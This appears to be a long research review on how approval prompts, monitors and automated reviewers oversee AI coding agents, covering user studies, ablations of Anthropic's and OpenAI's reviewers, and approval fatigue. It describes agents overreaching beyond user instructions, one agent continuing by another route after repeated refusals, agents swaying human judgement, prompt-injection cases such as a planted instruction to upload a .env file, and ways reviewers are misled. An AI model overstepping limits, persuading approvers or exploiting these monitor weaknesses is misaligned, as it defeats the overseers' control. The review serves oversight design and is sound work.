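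The median decision also took 22 seconds longer with the full log than with the short description, and the workload score rose from 27.3 to 44.3. The extra time and effort are tolerable for an occasional request to send a contract, but not worthwhile for a routine package download.

### What the arrangement added

The ledger and the log contain the same facts, so a difference in approvals should come from how the screen arranges them. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. Hossain and colleagues then fitted a model that adjusts for task domain, workflow length and the order of the requests. It also accounts for differences in how readily people approve requests and how easy the scenarios are.

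The adjusted difference was −7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval of −19.7 to 3.8. The ledger probably reduces unsafe approvals, but the results are also consistent with no effect.

Two other comparisons are similarly uncertain. Adjusted comprehension was 5.1 points higher with the ledger, with an interval of −4.1 to 14.8. Approval of legitimate requests was 1.7 points lower, with an interval of −10.9 to 7.5, so the ledger could be leading people to reject noticeably more legitimate requests. Only the time saving is reasonably clear, at 5.4 seconds per decision with an interval of 0.1 to 11.0. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

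The ledger seemed to help in long workflows. In 12-step tasks, volunteers approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with it and 20 of 60 with the log. But when a violation depended on a connection across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

These two results may be compatible. In a long workflow, the decisive link may be short, such as one file written from one spreadsheet, and the hard part is finding it among ten irrelevant events. The ledger shows the reviewer that link. But if the agent copies rows into a draft, merges the draft with a second file and exports a page of the result, the reviewer has to follow the whole chain, and a single sentence about the attachment may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing such cases as a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation, but they have not tested this. With only 30 decisions per screen, the equal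 counts could also hide a real difference of 20 points in either direction.

### Faster checks without fewer missed errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) also studied how to present an agent's history, with less encouraging results. Its three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm, used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its steps as text and screenshots. In the last two studies, participants judged finished answers rather than approving pending actions.

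In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The display listed the agent's steps throughout, but participants found it long and repetitive.

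The second study tested three kinds of summary, with the full record still available beside them: a flowchart of the steps in order, a short text linking each claim to a screenshot, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and which assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary was used with different tasks, so these figures don't reliably rank the three. In their explanations, people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

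For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full record and compared this version with the ordinary display. Each participant judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. The new version cut the average time to identify a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 35 of 48 judgements to 37 of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from accepting more correct answers.

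Their confidence when they missed those errors rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. With only eleven cases on each side, the interval for this effect only just excludes zero. Still, confident mistakes are a serious problem for an approval prompt, because a reviewer who feels sure has no reason to open the underlying events or ask a colleague.

One likely cause is that the researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met appeared with a green tick. The ledger avoids this problem because it draws on a recorder outside the agent and gives no verdict. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, confidence also matched accuracy better with the ledger than with the log. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.143 with the ledger and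 0.164 with the log, where lower is better.

That improvement is less reassuring than it looks. A Brier score falls when people make fewer mistakes, even if they remain just as sure of the ones they make. The volunteers also never saw a false statement in the ledger. Hossain and colleagues call for a study with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries, which would be a much harder test.

Related work suggests that people often look at evidence without getting what they need from it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed level across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied considerably. Eight participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) described watching an agent live on a split screen and often missing its actions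 because they were switching between those actions and its written plan. A history panel beside an approval prompt could divide attention in the same way, which is a reason to show a few relevant events and keep the rest one click away.

### How seldom people notice a compromised agent

The people in these studies knew that their job was to check something. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead studied people who were using an agent to get work done. Each of the 303 paid participants did three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. Afterwards the researchers asked them whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

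Each participant saw one of three warnings. The share who noticed something was 8.6% with a disclaimer at the start, 20.0% with a reminder attached to every response, and 25.0% with a dialog that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. Li and colleagues say that only 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although elsewhere they give the same figure as the rate of noticing with the disclaimer alone.

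The paper is also inconsistent about its group sizes. The text describes three groups of about 100 people, while the tables have one group of 183 and two of 60. The overall noticing rate of 14.1% fits only the tables. The ranking of the warnings is plausible, but the exact percentages deserve some caution.

These rates aren't directly comparable to the refusal rates reported by Hossain and colleagues, who asked for a decision on every request. But the comparison of warnings does support stopping the agent to ask the person a question, as an approval prompt does, because a notice that appears once and then disappears is much less effective.

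Interruption helped most where people could check the output easily. In the cover letter task, the share who noticed a problem was 6.3% with the disclaimer and 40% with the dialog. In the web search task, the figures were 9.8% and 50%. In the email task, where the agent leaked information, they were only 9.3% and 15%, and this task is the closest to an outbound action. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the effort of checking, since an odd letter is obvious but an email exchange takes careful reading. If they are right, showing the relevant history next to the request should help by making it easier to check, though they did not test this.

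The warnings also reassured some participants who had missed the attack. These participants took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected, and trusted it more. A detailed history of tool calls might have the same effect on an approver who never reads it.

### Older research on firewalls and phones

Studies of firewall and phone permission prompts also suggest that context matters, but they don't test an agent's history. In *Towards improving the usability of personal firewalls*, Raja found that users of the Windows Vista firewall made configuration errors partly because they misunderstood how it worked. In the later *A brick wall, a locked door, and a bandit*, Raja and colleagues compared their own firewall warnings, designed around a physical scene, with text warnings modelled on a popular product. The visual warnings improved comprehension and made safe behaviour more likely.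 They seem to have helped by explaining the risk more clearly, not by showing what had happened earlier. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues logged how apps used protected data on 36 people's phones, then interviewed the participants. At least 80% would have preferred to prevent at least one request. The researchers were interested in access that users did not expect, so the result supports judging a request by its circumstances, but it doesn't show that people judge better when a prompt displays those circumstances.

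### Whether the results carry over to a network gate

No published study seems to have tested network-level prompts that include the agent's tool-call history. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers judged tool calls, so the more detailed screens named the file and its recipient, which a network proxy's prompt may not show. Linking the connection to its tool call would add both the exact arguments and the history to the prompt. In the study, showing the arguments alone was associated with a drop in unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 43.3%. A network prompt therefore has more room to improve than the prompts in the study.

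The volunteers always saw a complete and correct record, but software at a network gate can match a connection to the wrong tool call. A single command, such as one that installs a package, can also open many connections, so the approver might see the same history several times in a row.

Expertise doesn't obviously solve the problem. In the study by Li and colleagues, people with advanced IT or coding experience noticed problems slightly less often than other participants with all three warnings (for example, 22.2% against 26.5% with the interrupting dialog), though Li and colleagues report no significance test for these differences. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 201 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose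 failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the others for six of seven action types. This difference is based on self-reports, and it may arise because people in such jobs see more approval prompts.

None of this work tested security staff whose main job is to review requests. Unlike volunteers, they would have advantages such as knowing which destinations are normal for the company. But a security operator has to learn the task from the prompt, while a developer usually knows it already. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that the practitioners' decisions depended on an action's scope and risk, and on whether it fitted the task. The triggering task is therefore at least as important for professional reviewers as for users.

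There is also little evidence on overeager agents, because the unsafe requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were all malicious. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions under different permission systems. According to a summary by Salerno and colleagues, the study had 113 participants, and a person explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Overreach may be harder to spot than an attack because each step serves the user's goal. Yan varied how decisions were made but gave everyone the same descriptions of the actions, so the study can't show whether a fuller history would have helped.

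The approval rate is the hardest result to apply elsewhere, because half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were malicious, while in most workplaces the share will be tiny. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and reviewers behave exactly as the volunteers did. With the short description, they would approve 5 or 6 of the unsafe requests and refuse about 82 legitimate ones. With the full log, they would approve about 3 unsafe requests and refuse about 124 legitimate ones. The log would stop two more leaks, but reviewers would mistakenly refuse about 40 more requests and spend roughly six more hours reading. That may be worth it where a leak would be disastrous and a refusal only means a retry, but hardly for every outgoing connection.

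Reviewers probably wouldn't behave exactly as the volunteers did. Half of the requests in the study were violations, while a reviewer at work might see hundreds of harmless requests before a bad one. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk under those conditions, and recommend that future studies vary the share of violations. We don't yet know whether reviewers would still read the tool-call history closely enough to benefit from it.

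## Which parts of the history help a reviewer, and which mislead?

The user's own words and the recorded tool calls seem to help a reviewer most, and the agent's explanation of its request helps least. This ranking comes mainly from tests of automated reviewers, because the user study by Hossain and colleagues didn't test the user's restriction and the recorded tool calls separately. Separate tests are easier with automated reviewers because developers can rerun the same cases with one part removed.

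### What Anthropic and OpenAI show their reviewers

The automated reviewer in Claude Code is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Before each review, Anthropic's software removes the tool outputs, the agent's messages and the descriptions the agent attaches to its calls. If the agent reads one file and then uploads another, the reviewer gets both commands, but not the contents of the first file or the agent's reason for the upload. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent.

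Anthropic tested the reviewer with other inputs on overeager actions from its employees' real sessions. The reviewer did worse when it also read the agent's messages and the tool outputs. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that the user had plainly asked for.

This is the most direct comparison available, but the collection contains only 52 actions, and Anthropic gives no figures for the different inputs. It seems to have added the agent's messages and the tool outputs together, so either could have caused the harm. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and reduces the influence of the agent's framing. Both reasons would apply to people too, and length probably matters more to a person, who can't read a hundred tool calls in a few seconds.

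OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the Codex reviewer gets more information: the exact request and a compact transcript. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the progress updates the agent showed the user, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does.

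Anthropic hides tool outputs and the agent's prose from its reviewer to guard against manipulation. Hostile instructions reach an agent through tool outputs, so a reviewer that never reads those outputs can't follow the instructions in them. The agent also can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision if the reviewer never reads its prose. But this makes some requests harder to judge. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123, which the user never named, Anthropic's reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a query result or made it up. The Codex reviewer could read the query result to check.

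*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's reviewer as weighing the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. Tool outputs often contain the only evidence about the environment, which is a good reason to show them to the reviewer. But Trębacz and colleagues report no comparison of different inputs to the reviewer. They also found in testing that attackers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but they don't say which part of the transcript misled it.

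The companies' published error rates can't settle the disagreement, because each company used its own test cases. Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks against both products, but the underlying agents differed so much in their resistance to injection that the results can't isolate the effect of the reviewer's inputs.

### What a monitor misses without each part

Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor with parts of the record removed. The monitor makes no calls to a language model, so persuasive text can't sway it. They used 80 cumulative violations and, to check for false alerts, 120 legitimate requests.

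| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations caught | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 (86.2%) | 5 of 120 |
| Without lineage links | 48 of 80 (60.0%) | 6 of 120 |
| Without the accumulated record of earlier steps | 16 of 80 (20.0%) | 3 of 120 |
| Without the user's policy | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 15 of 120 |
| With partial records | 51 of 80 (63.8%) | 8 of 120 |

The 20.0% figure follows almost by definition, since the request alone doesn't reveal a cumulative violation. The result without the user's policy is more informative. Given a record of what the agent had done but not what the user had forbidden, that monitor missed most of the violations and raised three times as many false alerts.

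Without the user's words, Anthropic's reviewer also blocked too much, but it missed fewer dangerous actions, while this monitor missed more. The kind of danger probably explains the difference. Deleting a branch or publishing a file looks risky to any reviewer, and the user's words can only show that it was allowed. But emailing a spreadsheet to an approved auditor looks harmless unless the reviewer can see from the user's words that it is wrong. An approver whose prompt omits the user's instruction is therefore most likely to miss the leaks that look ordinary.

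The 80 cases are scripted variants of 16 attacks, so small differences in the table mean little. The results also show what information a program needs, not what a person would use. Without lineage links, the monitor can't connect report.csv to the invoices, but a person who reads that the agent selected invoice rows and then wrote a file may well guess the connection. A tired person could also overlook a link that the monitor would always apply.

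### The user's words

The triggering task can show what the user asked for and ruled out. Hossain and colleagues quote the user's restriction exactly, so that the approver doesn't judge from memory or a paraphrase.

An approver can read too much permission into the user's words. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code), and the agent tried to force-push, which can overwrite the branch's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

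Under Anthropic's current rule, a message overrides one of the reviewer's ordinary blocks only if it directly and specifically describes the action. "Force-push this branch" qualifies, but "clean up the repo" does not. Nobody seems to have tested whether people make the same mistake as the reviewer, but they might well, since a plausible request feels natural to approve when it appears beside a vague instruction. An approver who gave the instruction at least knows what it meant.

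The display also has to show who wrote each instruction. When one agent hands part of a job to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. Anthropic therefore reviews the task at handover, while the reviewer can still see that an agent chose it.

Standing instructions raise a similar problem. Anthropic's reviewer ignores any settings for it that are stored in a project's folder, because a downloaded project could supply rules that favour an attacker. But it does read the project's CLAUDE.md, which usually comes with the project too. An approval prompt should therefore not present text from such a file as something the user typed.

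The user's later messages matter as much as the first. If the user first wrote "summary totals only" and then "she can have the March rows as well", an approver shown only the first message would refuse an email that the user had permitted.

### Tool calls and their arguments

Tool calls show what the agent did, which can clarify a request that is unclear on its own. If the agent asks to run a script called fix.py, the command doesn't reveal what the script will do, but an earlier call contains the code the agent wrote in it. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to judge that code rather than the harmless-looking command that runs it.

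In the invoice case, a reviewer with Anthropic's inputs could catch the breach without reading any tool outputs, as long as the tool calls' arguments show that the agent selected raw rows.

Tool calls mislead when the approver mistakes the agent's choices for facts. The agent picks file names, search terms and identifiers, and a precise job number looks reliable even if the agent guessed it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job whose name was the closest match. The cancel command would have looked the same if the user had supplied the job number.

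A shortened history can also look complete. Lin's *fix(guardian): don't throw away transcript when over budget* describes a fault in the Codex reviewer (called "guardian" in the code). When the user's messages alone exceeded the available space, the software replaced the entire transcript with a short placeholder, so the reviewer could lose the recent tool call and result that explained a network request. Lin's fix keeps a compact transcript instead. The reviewer's first version, *Add guardian approval MVP*, already put a marker wherever it had cut a long entry. Approval prompts for people need the same marker, since an approver who sees four steps may not suspect that forty are missing.

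### Tool outputs

A tool call's output can show where an identifier came from, whether an upload failed, or what a file contains. When OpenAI investigates security alerts, its triage agent reads the original request, the tool activity and the tool results to work out why Codex did something unusual. OpenAI also reports that a code review model that sees only the changed lines works fastest but often misses how the change interacts with the rest of the code. These tasks differ from approving a request, but both suggest that some errors can't be seen without the surrounding material.

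Anthropic replies that its reviewer rarely needs outputs. In its example, an agent reads a file containing a planted instruction to post the project's .env file, which often holds passwords, to an outside address, and then tries to do so. The reviewer never sees the instruction, but sending secrets to an outside address is wrong whatever prompted it. This approach works when the action looks bad in itself, but less well for job abc123, where the output would show whether the request is right.

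It is especially uncertain here whether findings about models apply to people. A model may obey a tool output that tells it to approve, while a person would probably find such an instruction alarming. But people can believe a false claim. If the vendor's note in the invoice case said that the auditor now needs individual rows, an approver might take this as useful background and allow the email. A sensible compromise is to keep outputs collapsed until the approver opens them, and to label each with its author. A label such as "Text from a supplier's file" invites more caution than unlabelled text in the agent's log.

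### The agent's explanations

Some products ask the agent to explain its requests. MCPlexer's *Tool Approvals* describes a gateway that holds a sensitive tool call, asks the calling program for a justification, and shows the approver that justification with the tool's name and arguments. The record also lists the model, session and workspace, but it has no field for the user's instruction or the earlier tool calls, so the only explanation on the screen for the request is the agent's.

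Such an answer is weak evidence because an agent can produce a good reason for almost any request. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little it should change the approver's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad} \mid r)}{P(\text{good} \mid r)} = \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})} \times \frac{P(r \mid \text{bad})}{P(r \mid \text{good})}$$

Here $r$ is a plausible reason, and the last fraction is the share of bad requests that come with one divided by the share of good requests that do. Suppose agents give a plausible reason for 95% of bad requests and 98% of good ones. Reading one then lowers the odds that the request is bad by about 3%. By comparison, Hossain and colleagues' monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations and 5 of 120 legitimate requests, so in a similar setting an alert would multiply those odds by about 21.

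An overeager agent may sincerely explain that it chose a public link because the internal drive was down and the link was the quickest way to deliver the file. That explanation doesn't authorise the action. Anthropic gives examples of more dangerous claims, such as that the user "implicitly approved it earlier". A hurried approver could mistake such a claim for a record of consent.

Codex partly separates facts about the system from the agent's claims. Cunningham (2026), in *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, changed the code so that the reviewer learns the actual reason the sandbox or network refused a command, without including the agent's justification in that reason. The reviewer still reads the agent's progress updates.

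Explanations are useful when the approver can check them. If the agent claims that the auditor asked for the rows in her last email, the approver can open that email. In the invoice log, the cover note describes the attachment as a summary but the record shows raw rows, and this contradiction is a warning. An explanation that counts against the agent deserves more weight than one in its favour. Anthropic notes that monitoring a model's reasoning can catch bad intent behind harmless-looking actions, which Anthropic's own reviewer can't do. A separate monitor could read the reasoning without showing it to the approver.

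### Lineage and the sentence that sums it up

In the monitor test, the monitor missed 21 more violations out of 80 when the lineage links were removed. But an approver usually sees lineage as a one-sentence summary, and a wrong summary can do more harm than none. A careful approver who has no summary knows that the attachment's contents still need checking, but one who reads in the prompt that it contains supplier totals has a reason to stop checking. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could produce the overreliance that their design is meant to prevent.

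In their user study, volunteers refused 75.8% of unsafe requests with the ledger and 67.5% with the plain log. If a wrong summary led people to approve every unsafe request it described, the ledger would still do better than the log as long as fewer than roughly 11% of summaries were wrong. With complete records, the monitor missed 7 of 120 violations (5.8%) and returned "unknown" for another 6, so it would meet that threshold. But the ledger's advantage over the log may be zero, in which case even a few wrong summaries would leave people worse off than with the log.

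Attacks and gaps in the record shrink the margin. The monitor caught 75.0% of cumulative violations when Hossain and colleagues used attacks adapted to it, and 63.8% when it had only partial records. When evidence was missing, their automatic gate blocked whatever the monitor couldn't judge. Unsafe effects therefore rose only from 6 of 120 attacked runs with complete records to 8 with partial ones, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 83.3% to 76.7%.

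### Facts about the destination

An approver may need facts that appear nowhere in the agent's history, such as whether a repository is public or whether the company has dealt with a recipient before. The best evidence for showing approvers these facts comes from a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened its reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, including repository visibility, the state of the version-control system, and rules for handling data. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

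On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. The improvement therefore extended beyond known cases. But Anthropic added several kinds of context at once, so we can't tell from this result how much repository visibility contributed.

Facts about the destination mislead when they are assumed rather than checked. Anthropic's reviewer treats a repository as private unless its name, its host or something else the reviewer can read indicates otherwise. The agent may have run a command that showed the repository was public, but the reviewer doesn't read that command's output. A software reviewer needs some default, but a human approver should see whether the repository was just confirmed to be private or only assumed to be.

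A label such as "trusted" can also mislead, as it would for the auditor, because a trusted recipient may still not be cleared for every type of data. Anthropic's rules address this by considering the destination together with the type of data, so a private repository may receive confidential material but not passwords or personal data. A prompt should likewise show the recipient next to a description of what that recipient would get.

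### A sample card for the invoice request

The card below is for the request to send report.csv to the auditor. Nobody has tested the card as a whole, and several of its fields are based on design judgement.

| Field | What the approver sees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send report.csv and a cover note to the auditor | People approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw exact arguments |
| User's instruction | "summary totals only", typed by the user, with no later change | Monitor test without the policy; Anthropic's input comparison |
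| Contents | 1,840 raw rows copied from invoices.xlsx | Monitor test without lineage; benefit to people uncertain |
| Supporting steps | Events 3 and 4, with a control to open each | Monitor test without earlier steps; opening them on demand is a design judgement |
| Recipient | Approved contact; address from the company's contacts (event 8) | Environmental facts helped Anthropic's reviewer; showing the address's origin is a design judgement |
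| Outside text | The agent read a supplier's note (event 2) before copying the rows | Design judgement |
| Missing records | None for the attachment | Monitor test with partial records; the wording is a design judgement |
| Agent's description | "The summary is attached" (not verified) | Design judgement; Anthropic's reviewer works without it |

The instruction appears directly above the contents so that the approver reads "summary totals only" and "1,840 raw rows" together. The line about outside text is there so that the approver knows where to look before letting the agent continue. It leaves open whether the supplier's note caused the copying, because that can't be proved from the record.

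The agent's description is the field that least clearly belongs on the card. Anthropic's comparison is a reason to drop it, but that comparison involved a model reading whole transcripts, while a person would read one labelled sentence next to the fact that contradicts it. If the record can't establish what was in the file, the card has no fact to contradict the description and should leave it out.

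The card includes no verdict. Hossain and colleagues left the verdict off their ledger to keep the comparison with the log fair, not because they had found verdicts harmful. A line such as "this breaks the user's instruction" would probably save time when the monitor is right. But approvers would also be tempted to skip the evidence, and would then follow the monitor when it is wrong.

If a remote tool server had produced report.csv, the contents field would have to change. It could read "Unknown: a remote server produced this file from invoices.xlsx", with a control to open the attachment.

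## What does a long run of approval prompts do to the reviewer?

A well-designed card helps only if the approver reads it, and someone who has just approved dozens of harmless requests may not read it. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Most testers approved the command even early on, so repetition can explain only part of the problem.

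### Habit, trust and lack of time

"Approval fatigue" refers to several different problems. One is habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps happening. After sixty prompts that look the same, an approver may still glance at the screen and press the key but no longer notice which file is going to whom. If habituation is the cause, people should catch fewer bad requests as prompts accumulate, and more again after a break or a change in the prompt's appearance.

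Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output even when other evidence points the other way, doesn't depend on a long run of prompts. An approver who trusts the agent may approve its first request, assuming the agent had a good reason for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that a model's answer was accurate. A tidy command with a sensible file name could reassure an approver in the same way.

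Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes a recent Anthropic experiment in which fifty analysts evaluated a fictional farm advice programme with the help of Claude Code. At each of four decisions about method, the researchers randomly picked one of two reasonable options for the agent to argue for. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When the agent argued against a preference an analyst had already stated, the analyst switched 60% of the time. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* rightly objects that both options were defensible, so an analyst could follow the agent without making a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that agents sway experts, but it didn't measure how often experts accept a bad request.

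An alert, sceptical reviewer can also run out of time. In an Anthropic study of its own staff, reported by Inc. Russia, agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to reply. Even a non-technical employee would have needed half the working day to read everything their agents produced. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect delivery pressure and a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

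One interviewed practitioner refused several times, and the agent then carried on by another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. Someone in that position could reasonably conclude that refusing achieves little, which is a further reason to give up on it.

The cause matters because the remedies differ. Changing the look of the prompt might reduce habituation, but it won't help a developer with a release due in ten minutes. The approval log doesn't show the cause, since it records the same keypress in every case.

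### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users click through reflexively, while granting that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That concession undermines the inference. The overall approval rate $A$ is

$$A = (1-\pi)L + \pi U$$

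where $\pi$ is the share of requests that are unsafe, $L$ is the legitimate approval rate and $U$ is the unsafe approval rate. Suppose one request in a thousand is unsafe and reviewers approve every legitimate one. A perfect reviewer, who refuses every unsafe request, then has an approval rate of 99.9%. A reviewer who approves everything without looking has a rate of 100%. The difference between them is a tenth of a percentage point, which would disappear among refusals made for other reasons.

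On the same assumption, at least 29 of every 30 requests that Claude Code users refused were harmless, since users refused 3% of all requests and at most 0.1% were unsafe. Presumably they often refused because the agent was about to waste time or do the job in a way they disliked. Users therefore do pay some attention to prompts, but the refusal rate doesn't show whether they would notice a leak.

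The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad steps. People who switched to the automated reviewer also dropped out of the count. Anthropic doesn't say how it calculated either figure or whether the two cover similar users.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they clearly don't approve whatever appears on the screen. But a plan is open to revision, and a user may send one back over a matter of taste, so the gap between 39% and 3% probably exaggerates the difference in attention.

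### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

To measure attention, a researcher has to know which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with the agent in an environment built for the study, which they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on the same commands.

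The table combines the two sets of decisions. Anthropic gives the totals, the 800 and the 6, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated reviewer caught 89.0%. With $\hat{p} = 143/1053$ as the testers' detection rate and $n = 1053$, the usual 95% confidence interval is

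$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.136 \pm 0.021$$

or about 11.5% to 15.6%. By the same formula, the automated reviewer's interval runs from about 87% to 91%. Chance can't explain a gap that wide. But these intervals cover only the luck of the draw among similar testers facing similar commands, and they would be just as narrow if the testers behaved nothing like developers at work.

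The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed (5.2%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (14.6%). Some commands may have looked more innocent to both. If either the testers or the automated reviewer could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, compared with 937 for the automated reviewer alone.

The decline in refusals within sessions accounts for only about 4% of the 910 misses, by a rough estimate from the totals. If testers had kept refusing at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands, 36 more than they did. The decline would account for a larger share in a working day with hundreds of prompts, but still a modest one, because testers missed about 95% of the commands after 50 prompts and would have missed 83% even at the early rate.

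So most of the failure was already present near the start. The testers may have been used to clicking "approve" in other software, trusted the agent, hurried to finish, or not understood the command. Anthropic's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Even the decline has more than one possible cause, since an agent earns some trust by taking fifty sensible steps.

### Weaknesses in the design

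Anthropic published the experiment in the article announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default, so the company had an interest in human reviewers doing poorly. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, which offers some protection against bias. But Anthropic doesn't list the commands or say how experienced the testers were with coding agents. "Clearly dangerous" is the company's own description, and someone who rarely uses a terminal may miss a danger that a systems administrator would recognize.

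Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the automated reviewer refused harmless commands in this experiment. Blanket refusal probably doesn't explain the 89%, though, because an earlier version of the automated reviewer blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in a separate test on employees' sessions.

A more serious problem is that the testers had none of their own code at risk. Someone who knows the environment exists only for a study may sensibly assume nothing in it can do real damage. A developer whose own files and passwords are on the machine has more reason to read the command. But the testers also knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

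Research on financial incentives gives some reason to doubt that higher stakes would fix the problem. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. When an AI offered deliberately wrong suggestions, accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while confidence almost doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. However, the participants risked only a small payment, which is much less serious than leaking an employer's source code, and they were answering questions rather than approving commands.

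Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Suppose a careful tester studies each prompt and finishes the task after twenty, while a fast one clicks through seventy. If the dangerous prompt could be swapped in at any point in a session, only fast testers could see it after fifty prompts. Detection would then be lower late in the session even if nobody's attention had changed. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise, but this can't rule out a difference between the testers who saw the dangerous prompt early and those who saw it late.

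The size of the late group is missing too. If it had 100 testers, about five caught the command, and the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 11%. The late group would probably still differ from the early group, but the 5% figure would be quite uncertain.

The programmer Simon Willison commented on the results on his blog the next day. He accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but noted that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He mainly doubted Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection and wanted more independent confirmation of them. He did not examine the design of the tester experiment, so his comment is at most a partial check on it. Anthropic's 22 October 2026 update to its article covers the rollout and adds nothing about the experiment.

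We still don't know what a careful reviewer would catch. The automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and in March Anthropic wrote that it was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured typical testers, few of whom seem to have been careful. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did much better with a plain prompt, refusing 45% of unsafe requests. But they knew that reviewing was their job, and each made only a dozen decisions.

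### What users do in their own work

Many users respond to prompts by reducing how many they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node. Allowing an interpreter permits almost anything in practice, because a Python script can delete or upload files.

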